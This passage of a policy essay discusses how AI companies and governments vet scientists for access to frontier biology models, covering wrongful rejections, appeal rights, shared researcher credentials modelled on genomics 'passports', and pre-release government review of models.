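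In the invented example above, vetting rejected 3,000 honest scientists to keep out three harmful people. Those 3,000 rejections are false positives of the vetting. They would probably mostly affect the small institutions and independent researchers who already struggle to meet the access programmes' conditions.

The problem is worse for researchers in countries that the companies don't serve, because they can't qualify however good their records are. Chikungunya, the virus in the first of Anthropic's cases, spreads mainly in tropical and subtropical countries, where scientists may have the most practical reason to study it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes discussion at the G7 of a "trusted partners" scheme for selected countries, and predicts that it will increase fears of a gap between countries with access and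 those without.

Anthropic and OpenAI also decide for themselves whom to trust, and a scientist turned down by a private company has no general right to an outside review. The select agent rules are fairer in this respect, because a person denied access can appeal in writing to the government. AI companies could copy this fairly cheaply by giving written reasons for rejections and letting an outside panel review disputed cases. The reasons might have to be vague when they depend on secret intelligence, but a panel with security clearance could still check them.

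Shared credentials would address more of the problem. The "passport" standard of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health is one model. Under it, one organisation vouches for a researcher, and databases of sensitive genetic data can use that record when deciding whether to grant access. For AI, a university consortium or scientific society could vet independent researchers and small laboratories that can't meet each company's conditions on their own. A researcher would apply once, and an organisation that found misuse could warn every developer at the same time.

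A government could issue the credential instead. For example, the UK Statistics Authority accredits individual researchers who want to use confidential official data and publishes a register of them. A government can check criminal records and intelligence that a scientific society can't see, and is easier to hold to a formal appeals process.

Sharing credentials across developers makes each failure more harmful. A researcher who was wrongly rejected would lose access to every model, and a thief who stole one credential could use it with every developer. A US government credential would be of little use to a virologist in a country on bad terms with Washington. An international body might be more acceptable to that virologist, but governments would have to trust its checks. A reasonable compromise is for several approved bodies to issue credentials to a common standard, while each developer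 continues to monitor the use of its own models.

### The US government's part

The US government already helps shape access to the strongest biology models. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the government, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify who makes the final decision on an applicant. OpenAI acts more as a supplier to the government. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026), it extended access to its GPT-Rosalind biology model to US government partners and vetted developers working on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness.

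In cybersecurity, officials may have gone further. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes a July CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of organisations in their cyber programmes. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said companies took part voluntarily. That denial is hard to accept fully, because export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only weeks earlier. But the CNBC report was about cyber models, so it isn't evidence that officials approve individual biologists.

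Outsiders can't check the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had not published it by September.

Supporters of a larger government role differ on whether to focus on users or models. Weber wants only trusted researchers to use the most capable biology models, and would exclude researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because, he says, those countries are still developing banned weapons. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is more concerned with the models. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he says the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for major national security risks. Gounder quotes his complaint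 that no US policy requires such a review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks.

Reviewing a model before release could make it safer without involving officials in decisions about individual scientists. The review wouldn't determine which virologists should get access, so Inglesby's proposal and Weber's could both be adopted.

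Critics worry about both the restrictions and who controls them. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* opposes Anthropic's limits on biology and argues that the company partly brought the June export controls on itself by comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for regulation. In July, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, reacted to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had just matched or beaten Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. He warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if the US slows itself down. If a foreign model offers the same help in biology with weaker checks, US vetting will inconvenience honest scientists more than it hinders a weapons programme.

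Koblentz told Gounder that judging whether research belongs to a weapons programme requires evidence about the scientist's publications, the institution's funding and affiliations, and the country's wider activities. Intelligence agencies are much better placed than an AI company to know about the country's activities, but the company can see what the scientist is asking its model. Both have a reason to share what they know. However, government officials who can veto applicants could also use access as a bargaining tool in trade or foreign policy. Published criteria and an independent appeal would make that harder.
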